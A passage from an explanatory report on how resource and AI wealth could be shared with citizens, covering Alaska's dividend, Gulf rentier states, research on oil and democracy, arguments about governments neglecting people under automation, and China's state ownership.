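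The constitution thus protects the principal but leaves the dividend to each year's budget. A law that forced legislators to follow a dividend formula would be unconstitutional, as a legal memo published by the Alaska Legislature explains. Only another amendment could guarantee the payment, and the state House rejected one in April 2024.

The yearly draw comes from the earnings reserve, which is separate from the protected principal and which legislators can spend by ordinary vote. If they emptied it in a bad year, the state could run short of money for dividends and services while tens of billions of dollars remained locked in the principal. The fund's trustees want to merge the two accounts for this reason. Legislators are also supposed to move some earnings into the principal to make up for inflation, but they approved no such transfer in the year to June 2026, when it would have been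 about $1.5 billion.

### Dividends, schools or taxes

Alaska repealed its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax. The fund now provides most of the money that legislators can spend freely, so a larger dividend usually means less money for services, more withdrawals from savings or a new tax. The 2025 dividend cost $685 million, more than any state department's budget except education and health, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

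In April 2026 the state House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend and nearly $158 million in extra school funding (Smith, 2026). The final deal cut the dividend to $1,000. It added the $200 of energy relief because the war between the United States and Iran had raised oil prices and state revenue (KSTK, 2026). Schools were due another $115 million from the same windfall. Cutting the House's dividend by $500 saved more than $300 million, about twice the extra school funding in the House's budget.

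Legislators could instead tax incomes, which would take more from richer residents and also reach people who come to Alaska only to work. Opponents of using the fund's earnings for government made the point about visiting workers in an election pamphlet reproduced by the Alaska Legislature. A dividend cut falls entirely on Alaskans, but it is easier to pass because legislators only have to approve a smaller sum.

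### Have voters defended it?

Supporters of citizen dividends often argue that paying everyone creates a large group of voters who will defend the payments. Alaska provides some evidence for this. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using part of the fund's earnings to pay for government. No legislature has abolished the dividend, and since 2020 legislators have approved larger payments in election years. As a state senator, Mike Dunleavy introduced bills to repay the half of the dividend that Walker vetoed, and he was elected governor in 2018 after promising full dividends.

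But the voters' support did not keep the payment large. The legislature began regular transfers from the fund to the budget in 2018, despite the 1999 vote. In 2025 Dunleavy proposed dividends of about $3,900, and legislators approved roughly a quarter of that. Alaskans like both the principal and the dividend, yet legislators have left the principal alone and repeatedly cut the dividend. The obvious difference is that the constitution protects only the principal. Paying everyone probably makes it very risky for politicians to abolish the payment, but it hasn't stopped them from shrinking it when they needed money.

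### A bonus on top of wages

The employment studies provide little evidence about near-total automation. Jones and Marinescu put total dividends at about 7% of Alaskans' income from work, so the studies cover people who received a small bonus on top of their wages. Whether a payment makes people quit their jobs would also matter much less if few people had jobs. It would matter more whether the payment covered people's needs and whether they could rely on it.

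Alaska's fund is far too small to pay every resident a poverty-level income. At the 2025 poverty guideline for a single person, that would cost about $14.5 billion a year, or 3.6 times what the state now draws from the fund. At a 5% draw, the fund would need to hold about $290 billion. Paying out the entire current draw would give each resident about $5,400 and take away the state's main source of money for services.

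The fund would grow if automation raised the value of its investments, but it might miss part of the gain. Its managers say its recent returns have lagged their benchmark mainly because it holds relatively few expensive software and technology stocks.

The uncertainty would also matter more. In 2016 the governor's veto cost a family of four about $4,000, which a household with wages could usually absorb. If the dividend were most of a family's income, a similar cut could take away up to half of that income, and under the 2017 ruling they would have no legal claim to the money.

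## The Gulf monarchies: state wealth shared through jobs and services

The Persian Gulf oil monarchies are the closest existing cases of citizens living largely on income they do not produce. In Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, the state owns the oil and gas, and foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Citizens get their share mainly through government jobs, along with cheap energy, help with housing, and free schooling and health care. Political scientists call such countries rentier states because their governments rely mainly on rents and need little tax from citizens.

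### How the money reaches citizens

The Gulf states own their main oil producers, whereas Norway has to tax private oil companies. Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, for example, has a monopoly on everything from drilling to refining, so the profit already belongs to the state. None of the four countries taxes wages. The IMF's *Kuwait 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates that oil and state investments brought Kuwait's government about 71% of GDP in 2025, and everything else less than 7%. The government spent about 51% of GDP. If the other revenue covered 7 points of that, oil and investment income covered the remaining 44, which is a payout share of about 62%, compared with 46% for Norway's fund.

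Most of this money reaches citizens as salaries. About 80% of employed Kuwaitis work for the government, which offers shorter hours than private employers and pays 40% to 60% more for comparable jobs. In Qatar, government departments and state companies employed 82% of the citizens in the labour force in 2024, according to *Qatar*, a table from GLMM, a research programme on Gulf labour markets. Elsewhere, in rich and poor countries alike, the public sector seldom employs more than a third of workers.

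Kuwait's public wage bill is more than 31% of GDP, or about $50 billion a year. Population figures in Arab Times (2026) imply roughly 1.5 million citizens, which puts the wage bill at about $33,000 per citizen, including children. Only part of this is a share of the oil wealth, because some goes to the 130,400 foreigners in government jobs and much of it pays for teaching, policing and other useful work. But if the government pays 50% more than a private employer would, a third of each salary is a premium. That premium would average about $11,000 per citizen, close to the $11,500 of oil money that Norway plans to use per resident in 2027. When a job is unnecessary, the whole salary is in effect a transfer.

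Saudi Arabia also relies on salaries. In *The political economy of reforms under Vision 2030*, the political scientist Steffen Hertog calculates that the state spent 1,048 billion riyals in 2019, including 504 billion on public employees' pay but only 77 billion on social benefits. He traces the system to the late 1950s and 1960s, when the monarchy expanded public employment to weaken the appeal of Arab nationalists and other leftists. The government could also choose more freely who received jobs than who received other benefits.

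Energy subsidies cost Kuwait another 7% of GDP in 2024. Most of that went on electricity, and households that used more got a larger subsidy. The state also owns around 95% of the country's land, and gives citizens plots or houses with interest-free loans. This housing programme costs about 4% of GDP, including the money the state forgoes by not selling the land. More than 105,000 families are waiting for a plot or house.

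Sharing wealth through jobs becomes more expensive as the number of citizens grows. The IMF estimates that Kuwait's wage bill could reach 45% of GDP by 2050 if the government keeps hiring at its current pace. It also argues that high public pay has held back private business, because firms must offer Kuwaitis more to compete with the government.

### Who gets a share

Foreigners make up 94% of Qatar's labour force. They hold 99.4% of private-sector jobs there, 95.8% in Kuwait and 79.7% in Saudi Arabia, according to GLMM's table *GCC*. The UAE publishes no comparable figure. GPA's *Public-private employment divide persists* (2026) reports that Kuwait also has 883,308 domestic workers, all of them foreign.

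Gulf governments still class these migrants as temporary workers, according to Migration Information Source. Citizenship normally passes from father to child, and few migrants obtain it. The legal definition of a citizen therefore greatly affects what each person can receive.

The IMF puts the assets of Kuwait's state fund, the Kuwait Investment Authority, at 640% of GDP, or about $1 trillion. The table applies Norway's 3% spending guideline to that fund and to Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), which managed about $900 billion at the end of 2024.

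| Fund and who shares it | Value per person | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, citizens only | $670,000 | $20,000 |
| Kuwait, all residents | $196,000 | $5,900 |
| Saudi Arabia, about 20 million citizens only | $45,000 | $1,350 |
| Norway, all residents | $410,000 | $12,300 |

Kuwait has more wealth per person than Norway if only its citizens are counted, but less than half as much if all its residents are. Neither Gulf fund pays people a per-person share of its wealth.

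Migrants gain something from Gulf oil wealth because it creates jobs that usually pay more than they could earn at home, but they earn far less than citizens. At the end of 2025, the average monthly wage in Saudi Arabia was 11,103 riyals for Saudis and 4,131 for foreigners, Okaz reports. Hertog estimates that foreign workers earned 350 billion riyals in total in 2019 and sent more than a third of it, over $31 billion, abroad. If machines took over their jobs, the workers would lose that income, and neither they nor their families would have any claim on the income the machines generated.

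### Rich Kuwait and larger Saudi Arabia

Each citizen's share also depends on how many citizens there are. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE have few citizens and large funds, so they can still afford to give most citizens government jobs. Outside estimates put Abu Dhabi's biggest fund at around $1 trillion and Qatar's at around $500 billion. According to Hertog's *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf* (2023), young people in Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Oman, where oil income per head is lower, have lost the informal job guarantee that their parents had.

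The official share of employed Saudis working in the private sector reached 52.8% in mid-2025, according to Arab News' *Private sector dynamism driving labor market growth in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The true share may be lower, because published statistics leave out many people in the security services. Hertog estimated from the government's wage bill that about 3.6 million Saudis held public jobs around 2020. But Okaz gives a total of only 4.2 million employed Saudis in 2025, of whom about 2.4 million would be in private jobs and fewer than 2 million in public ones. Either Hertog's estimate is too high or the official total misses many people.

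The number of Saudis in private jobs rose from 1.70 million in 2018 to 2.41 million in 2024, according to GLMM's *GCC* figures for nationals, and women accounted for almost two thirds of the increase. Some specialists had doubted that Gulf citizens would take private jobs. A column from the Economic Research Forum (2017) predicted that if governments cut public employment while cheap foreign labour remained abundant, all but the most educated citizens would stop working. The Saudi increase partly disproves this, though some of these jobs may exist only on paper, since firms have to meet quotas for employing Saudis.

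The new jobs also tend to pay less. In early 2020 Saudis averaged 7,300 riyals a month in the private sector and 11,600 in the public sector. Hertog (2025) argues in *When rentier patronage breaks down* that young citizens without government jobs now form a separate class, and that this division helps explain political unrest in the region since the late 2000s. A state that shares wealth through jobs can therefore cut the next generation's share by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone.

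Even a rich Gulf state depends on selling oil. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gave Alaska a windfall, but it closed the Strait of Hormuz, Kuwait's main export route. The World Bank's *Kuwait*, published that April, forecast that the economy would shrink by 6.4% in 2026 if the disruption lasted three months. It still forecast a slight rise in government consumption. Kuwait could borrow or draw on its fund to keep paying salaries, but a poorer oil state might not have been able to.

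### Who controls the money

Ruling families direct most of the important funds. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's effective ruler, chairs the PIF. Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs MGX, Abu Dhabi's main AI investor. Kuwait's official budget figures leave out its fund's investment income, and the IMF has to rely on an outside estimate of the fund's size. Norway, by contrast, publishes its fund's holdings.

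Kuwait used to have the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf. Its members could question ministers and block laws, and for years they refused to let the government borrow. In May 2024 the emir suspended parliament for up to four years. Ten months later, the government enacted a law allowing it to issue debt for the first time since 2017.

Qataris elected two thirds of their national assembly, the Shura Council, in October 2021, but a referendum in November 2024 abolished the elections. BTI's *Qatar* (2026), a country report on democracy and governance, interprets the large majority for abolition as a sign that many Qataris feel they already take part in politics through public discussion forums. That may be right, but a referendum in a country that bans political parties is weak evidence. The Saudi king appoints every member of his country's assembly. In the UAE, voters selected by the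 authorities elect half of the assembly, which can only advise.

A government can also change who counts as a citizen, and anyone who loses citizenship may lose the benefits that come with it. Since 2024 Kuwait has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage. In Alaska, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court stopped the state from paying newer residents less than long-standing ones.

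### The pay cut that Saudi Arabia reversed

Rulers may still have to heed the public even where parliaments are weak. In September 2016, after oil had fallen as low as $28 a barrel, Saudi Arabia cut ministers' salaries by 20% and reduced other public employees' allowances. Reuters' *Saudi Arabia restores perks to state employees, boosting markets* (2017) describes these as the first pay cuts for government workers, who made up about two thirds of employed Saudis.

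Saudis complained about the pay cuts, and consumer spending fell. In April 2017 an online campaign called for protests in four cities. Its demands included restoring the benefits, a constitutional monarchy and a halt to the sale of shares in Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Security forces lined the streets of central Riyadh, and no protest seems to have taken place. That weekend the king restored the benefits. Argaam's *These are the Saudi pay cuts that were reversed by royal decree* (2017) lists annual raises and at least 21 allowances and bonuses as restored. In June he backdated the payments to the previous September, in the same series of decrees that made his son Mohammed crown prince, according to MEED's *Riyadh to return financial benefits to civil servants and military personnel*.

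The timing suggests that the rulers were worried about discontent. Public Finance Focus' *Saudi Arabia restores civil service perks* (2017) reports that the state news agency described the decision as a way to "comfort" citizens. But officials attributed it to an improved budget. Oil had recovered to about $52 a barrel, and the first-quarter deficit was less than half that of a year earlier. The government also had an economic reason to reverse the cuts, since Saudi shops depend on public employees' spending, and the king may have wanted goodwill before he changed the succession. All these motives could have played a part, and nobody outside the court can tell which mattered most.

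For the next few years the government compensated people when it took something away. It raised energy prices and introduced a 5% sales tax in January 2018, but also gave public employees a cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals a month and started paying cash to poorer households through the Citizen's Account programme.

In 2020, when oil prices collapsed again, the Saudi government tripled the sales tax to 15% and abolished the cost-of-living allowance, this time without compensation. Hertog estimates that the two measures could cost Saudi households 100 to 120 billion riyals a year, roughly a sixth of their total wages. Some Saudis privately called the higher tax the "NEOM tax", after the crown prince's planned desert city, but no organised resistance followed. The government kept the measures even after oil prices recovered.

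Hertog attributes the tougher approach to the leadership's growing confidence and its concentration of power. In November 2017 the authorities detained hundreds of princes, officials and businessmen in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel, which weakened the people best placed to oppose the crown prince. The 2017 reversal is evidence that discontent can influence an absolute monarchy, but the much larger cuts of 2020 suggest that this influence was limited and did not last. In both cases, Saudis had no vote or legal claim to defend their income.

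### Turning oil money into AI

The same funds are now investing in AI companies and data centres. MGX, which Abu Dhabi launched with the state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. By 19 November 2026, soon after Anthropic listed its shares, MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). MGX and its partners have also bought Aligned Data Centers, and MGX is planning up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity in France with the French AI company Mistral and a state investment bank.

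Some of the future profits will belong to other investors. MGX closed its first fund in 2026 with $49 billion in commitments. In *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, Nagraj (2026) reports interest from investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Dina (2026) notes in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that this was the first time Abu Dhabi had relied on outside money in this way.

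The Gulf states are building at home too. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's AI company, Humain, aims to have 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026) reports that Aramco bought 49% of the company in November 2026, paying about $2.6 billion in cash that year and contributing AI and digital assets, while the PIF kept the other 51%. Qatar's national AI company, Qai, has a $20 billion partnership with the investment firm Brookfield. If Growiec and colleagues' long-run model is right, these data centres could eventually be worth more to the Gulf states than their shares in AI developers.

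None of these states appears to have published a plan for sharing the returns with citizens. If MGX sold its Anthropic stake at the November price and Abu Dhabi divided the $20 billion gain among all Emiratis, each would get about $20,000, assuming there are roughly a million of them. No known rule entitles them to any of it, so the profits stay with MGX and its owners unless the rulers decide otherwise.

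The PIF tends to cite jobs when it describes how its investments benefit the country. AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf, notes that the fund's 2023 annual report credits it with creating 730,249 direct and indirect jobs since 2018, though Saudis don't hold all of them. Data centres need few permanent staff, and under near-total automation no investment would create many useful jobs. The Gulf states could keep hiring citizens for work that machines do better, since they already pay many people more than their work would earn elsewhere.

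The Gulf monarchies could also pay citizens directly. *Making wealth sharing more efficient in high-rent countries*, by Hertog, proposes replacing energy subsidies and surplus public jobs with an unconditional citizens' income. Citizens would keep the payment if they took private work, whereas today they need a government job to get the largest share of the oil money. Saudi Arabia already sends cash to poorer households through the Citizen's Account, whose monthly payment averaged 930 riyals (about $250) in July 2020. Extending it to all citizens would be fairly simple administratively, but it would cost far more, and the government could still cut the payments by decree.

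## Whether governments that live on rents stop answering to citizens

Saudis could not fight the 2020 cuts by voting, and political scientists have long suspected that oil money itself makes it easier for rulers to ignore their citizens. If they are right, a state that relied on income from machines might also come to ignore its citizens, even if its payments were generous at first.

### Taxes and bargaining

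In 1970, the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, described a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to states that receive the rents directly and where "only a few are engaged in the generation of this rent", while most people only distribute or spend it. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) sets out the theory that grew from these definitions.

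The idea that governments living on rents stop answering to citizens draws on European history. Kings in early modern England and France who wanted more tax had to bargain with the people who paid it, and many historians think that representative government grew out of that bargaining. A ruler with an oil field can avoid it. In Kuwait and Qatar, the political scientist Jill Crystal found that rulers became less accountable to the merchant class after the discovery of oil. Oil money can also pay for jobs and subsidies that keep people content, or for police to suppress dissent.

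Some specialists doubt that taxation makes governments answer to citizens. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they used the money. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, but no pressure for democracy.

An automated country that taxed its own AI companies would not quite fit Beblawi's definition, because much of the money would come from customers at home. It would still resemble an oil state in the way that matters here, since few people would produce the income and the government could collect it from a small number of firms. Rich democracies are a long way from that today. Taxes on employment provide 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*

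### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the theory to AI. They assume that AI will do almost any job better and more cheaply than a person, so companies that keep human staff will lose to companies that don't. Businesses would then profit without workers, and governments would raise revenue from those businesses instead of wages.

Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money as workers and taxpayers, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. Automation removes the financial reason. A government would get no return from schools that prepared children for jobs that no longer existed, so it would lose its incentive to fund them and, eventually, much else that people rely on.

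The premise about jobs is nearly the definition of near-total automation, and the one about revenue follows if governments manage to tax the companies. It is more doubtful that governments would then neglect their citizens, because they already spend heavily on people who will never repay them. Norway's national insurance, for example, supports many people who are too old or ill to work. Such spending has political support partly because pensioners vote and younger voters expect to become pensioners. Votes can therefore protect people who bring in no money, as long as votes count. Drago and Laine accept that an incentive to neglect citizens doesn't determine what a government will do, and they think democracy is probably necessary for resisting it.

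Their prediction also differs from that of many rentier-state theorists, who expect oil rulers to spend freely on their people to keep them quiet. A government can pay its citizens without giving them a say in how it rules, and the Gulf monarchies offer much more money than political say. Researchers often discuss both payment and political say under the term "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to have slower growth, more civil wars and less democracy than others.

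### Oil and democracy across countries

Ross tested the claim about democracy on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He used a democracy score from 0 to 10 and asked whether countries that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, scored lower five years later. He controlled for each country's earlier score, its income, its Muslim population and its membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower as a result. Other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other crops did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income goes mainly to private producers.

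The effect was larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field producing $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per head is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Ross notes that this is consistent with Norway, Britain and the United States, where large oil discoveries did no visible harm to democracy.

The tax explanation did less well. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on incomes, profits and sales were more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the oil effect by only 17%. Most of the effect must therefore work through something other than taxes, or reflect unmeasured differences between oil states and other countries. Such differences are a concern because the oil effect fell by about 60% when Ross controlled for whatever else the seven countries of the Arabian Peninsula have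 in common, though it remained statistically significant.

It is safer to compare each country with itself as its oil income changes, which removes the influence of anything about the country that stays the same. Ross reported in a footnote that when he tried this on his own data, the effect of oil was no longer significant. Haber and Menaldo did it on a much larger scale in 2011, with data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil makes countries less democratic. They judged that at most eight of 53 resource-reliant countries might have suffered from a resource curse.

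Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of these data come from years in which the theory predicts no effect. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the late 1960s a few international companies kept most of the profit from oil outside the West. Governments there seized control of the oil in the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. Andersen and Ross still found a strong effect of oil after 1980 when they compared each country with itself over time.

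This is a good reply, because the effect appears soon after governments began to collect the money, but it doesn't settle the matter. The years after 1980 include the collapse of the Soviet bloc, when many countries with little oil became democracies for reasons that had little to do with oil. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, tried several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, also point to exceptions. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while they were major oil producers, and oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

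A later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable. This claim is narrower than saying that oil turns democracies into dictatorships, and it is probably the most these comparisons can support.

For many countries, the oil industry before 1970 may be the closer parallel to AI. Oil companies had to bargain with governments for access to the oil. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) observes that AI companies already have the resource and offer it to governments. A country with no AI industry could lose its taxes on wages and receive no rents in their place. Its government might then depend as little on its citizens as an oil monarchy does, but lack the money to pay them.

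### Oil money and tax money in local government

Studies within a single country avoid many of these problems, because the places they compare share the same laws and much of the same history. In Brazil, the oil company Petrobras pays royalties to local governments, and geography largely determines which of them benefit. In 2000, royalties made up about 30% of revenue in the 25 municipalities that produced the most oil per person.

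*Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2009) found that municipalities with more oil reported spending more on housing, schools, health, transport and payments to households. But surveys of what residents actually had, such as housing, roads and welfare payments, found much smaller gains or none. Caselli and Michaels call the difference "missing money", some of which may have gone to officials. Oil revenue was associated with larger houses for municipal employees but not for other residents, and the biggest oil producers had more police operations and more news reports linking their mayors to corruption. These mayors faced regular elections, but a survey in the municipality with the most oil found that many residents had little idea how large the windfall was.

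The Brazilian study doesn't show whether tax money would have disappeared too. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016) compares royalties with property tax in Colombia. Royalties rise and fall with the world oil price. Property tax revenue jumps when a national agency revalues the land and buildings in a municipality, on a timetable that mayors can do little to influence. Property tax revenue improved basic services such as schooling and clean water at least ten times as much as the same amount of royalties. Royalties had almost no effect, even though the law reserved them for these services. Higher royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would find the mayor or other senior officials guilty of misconduct and remove them from office.

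Martínez suspects that people watch a government more closely when they pay for it, but his evidence for this is weaker. Protests about local services became more common when property tax revenue rose and less common when royalties did, but the difference could be due to chance.

An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, published by Weigel in 2020, tested whether taxing people makes them engage more with their government. The provincial government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods of a large city where almost nobody had paid property tax before. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31%. Most owners still hadn't paid, so a visit from the collector may have been enough to get some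 people involved. Martínez cites Paler's 2013 experiment in Indonesia, which compared people's reactions to taxes and windfalls, as evidence that people are more willing to hold a government to account when it taxes them.

These results suggest that taxing AI companies would not keep citizens involved the way taxing citizens does. Most voters would not see themselves paying the tax, so to them the revenue would look more like an oil royalty than a property tax. If the government owned the companies instead of taxing them, citizens' involvement would differ little.

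An equal cash payment might give people another reason to watch their government. Alaskans know exactly how much they receive from their fund, whereas many residents of Brazil's richest oil municipality could not say even roughly how much money the municipality had. But Alaska's legislators have repeatedly cut the dividend even though voters were watching.

### Why some oil rulers are generous

Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of Congo, where most people are extremely poor despite mineral deposits worth trillions of dollars. The comparison is weak evidence of what mineral wealth does, because Congo has been through colonial rule, dictatorship and long wars, while Norway had elections and a competent civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine agree that institutions matter, and cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became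 less democratic after discovering oil but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, when an autocrat who would rule for decades took power in each. Both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money.

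Eibl and Hertog think fear explains much of the difference. They expect oil rulers to keep as much money as they safely can, and to share it widely when they face a serious threat from below. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the south when he came to power. If they are right, rents alone don't determine how a government treats its people, and rulers who don't need taxes may still pay for schools and hospitals because they are afraid.

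Acemoglu and Robinson make the same threat central to their theory of democracy in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). An elite that faces a revolt can promise to share its wealth, but it can break the promise once the threat passes. Giving people the vote is more convincing because they keep some power over later decisions. The Saudi king restored benefits in 2017 without giving citizens any such power.

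Automation could change whether a ruler chooses to spend money on citizens. Suppose a purely selfish ruler can spend $20 billion a year on citizens to make an uprising less likely, and would lose a year's income if an uprising succeeded.

| Situation | Ruler's income | Chance of overthrow without payments | Chance with payments | Expected loss avoided | Does the ruler pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
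| Human police | $100 billion | 30% | 5% | $25 billion | Yes |
| Automated police | $100 billion | 6% | 1% | $5 billion | No |
| Automated police and a much richer economy | $1,000 billion | 6% | 1% | $50 billion | Yes |

With automated police, the payments are no longer worthwhile for the ruler. Growth can make them worthwhile again, because the same payments now cost only 2% of the ruler's income and the ruler has more to lose. This is a reason to doubt that automation would necessarily lead to neglect. But growth doesn't help if citizens can't threaten the ruler at all, since the payments would then buy the ruler nothing. Citizens would have to hope for generosity, and Drago and Laine reply to optimists about abundance that greed has no natural limit.

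Elected governments also fear losing office. An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone else's, and Alaska's legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. This protects citizens only as long as governments keep holding fair elections and accept the results.

### Replacing soldiers and officials

Even the harshest oil dictatorship needs people to run its ports, keep its accounts and arrest its opponents. Ross found that countries with more oil spend more on their armed forces relative to the size of their economies. But soldiers may have relatives among the protesters they are ordered to suppress.

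*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a government's dependence on its people does more than elections to keep it in line with what they want. A government can't treat its soldiers and police too badly, or the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. AI could weaken both checks if it took over surveillance, weapons and administration, and it might let a government break up a protest movement before it grew large enough to matter.

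Governments could stop answering to citizens without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because machines are cheaper than officials and because rival states are automating too. Elections might continue while politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Companies that profit from automation could use their money to influence politics, making it harder for voters to slow automation down. People might remain comfortable while losing influence or, in the extreme case, struggle to get food and shelter in a rich economy.

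Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar break between elites and everyone else, in which a country's military power would no longer depend on its population and elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome.

There are partial precedents for weapons changing who holds power. Drago and Laine retell one from the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so a small class of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Iron later let rulers arm much larger armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai, highly trained swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles. In each case the new weapons changed which people a ruler needed. Even rulers who hired foreign mercenaries because they distrusted their own subjects had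 to worry that the mercenaries would desert or change sides.

Studies of oil states reasonably support the claim that governments answer less to people whose money they don't need, but the evidence is mixed on whether those governments also neglect those people. The studies can't show how a government would behave if its security force could work without people, because no government has ever had such a force. The prediction that its rulers could safely neglect everyone therefore rests on reasoning about incentives.

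This reasoning also has gaps. Automated forces would need chips, electricity, repairs and software, so a ruler might depend on a few suppliers, perhaps foreign ones, instead of a million soldiers. Those suppliers could restrain the ruler, though they might use their position to protect themselves rather than the public. Military systems that refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers sometimes do, could also restrain the ruler if legislators required developers to build them that way and rulers couldn't remove the restriction.

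The transition may not be smooth either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose control. People who still have bargaining power can interrupt that progress. Dorrell cites American dockworkers, who won protection against fully automated equipment, and Hollywood screenwriters, who won limits on the use of AI after a strike of nearly five months. Both groups won these terms while their employers still needed them.

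This is an argument for settling the rules early. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI models and urges governments to pass it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a later government could repeal the tax, or collect it and keep the money. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, even democracy lasts only while elites expect to lose more from a coup than they would gain, and automated forces could greatly reduce those losses.

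Whether a government still answers to its citizens may depend largely on whether the country automates its workforce or its security forces first. If machines replaced workers while people still staffed the army and police, citizens would lose their wages, but a government that wanted to cancel elections would still need soldiers willing to help. A government that had already automated its security forces would not need that help.

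## China: state ownership and industrial policy

China's state owns oil companies, phone networks, railways and the biggest banks, and it is now buying into AI. But public ownership is not enough to share the returns on capital with households. Chinese households get relatively little public income, because state enterprises keep most of their profit and the government spends much of its own money on investment.

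### What the state owns

The central government owns about 100 large business groups, including State Grid, Sinopec and China Mobile, through an agency that acts as their shareholder. Provinces, cities and counties own many thousands of other firms, from water companies to car makers. The state also controls the largest banks, so it can influence which private firms get credit.

*Capital Accumulation, Private Property, and Rising Inequality in China, 1978–2015* (Piketty, Yang and Zucman, 2019) estimates that public property fell from 70% of the country's wealth in 1978 to 30% in 2015. Piketty and colleagues put the public share in rich countries close to zero, or below zero where government debts exceed assets. *Global Wealth Accumulation and Ownership Patterns, 1800-2025* (Bauluz, Brassac and colleagues, 2025) puts the public share for East Asia as a whole at 25% to 30%. China's own share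 may be higher, because the regional figure includes Japan, whose government is deeply in debt.

China's total wealth is about nine times its yearly national income, according to World Inequality Lab's *Regional Wealth Inequality*. If the state owns 30% of that, its net wealth equals about 2.7 years of national income. That is a lot, though Norway's oil fund alone is worth nearly five years of the country's output outside petroleum. Much of China's public wealth, such as schools, hospitals and government offices, also earns no profit.

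Asset totals that ignore debt can be very misleading. Caixin Global's *China’s State Financial Assets Worth About Half of Global GDP* (2018) reports that state-owned financial firms held 241 trillion yuan in assets in 2017. They also owed 217 trillion yuan, mostly to depositors and other creditors, so only about a tenth of the total was net wealth.

Inequality has grown a lot despite the state's large holdings. Between 1978 and 2015, the richest tenth's share of income rose from 27% to 41%, while the poorer half's share fell from 27% to 15%. Supporters of public ownership can point out that the state's share of wealth fell over the same period, though it remained far larger than in the West.

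### State money for chips and AI

Much of the state's newer investment goes through government guidance funds. A national or local government puts in some of the money, recruits other investors, and has a manager buy shares in companies whose industries the government wants to build up. By the end of 2023 there were more than 2,000 such funds, with about 7 trillion yuan in commitments, according to the data firm Zero2IPO. The best known is the national chip fund, which raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $100 billion in all at today's exchange rate.

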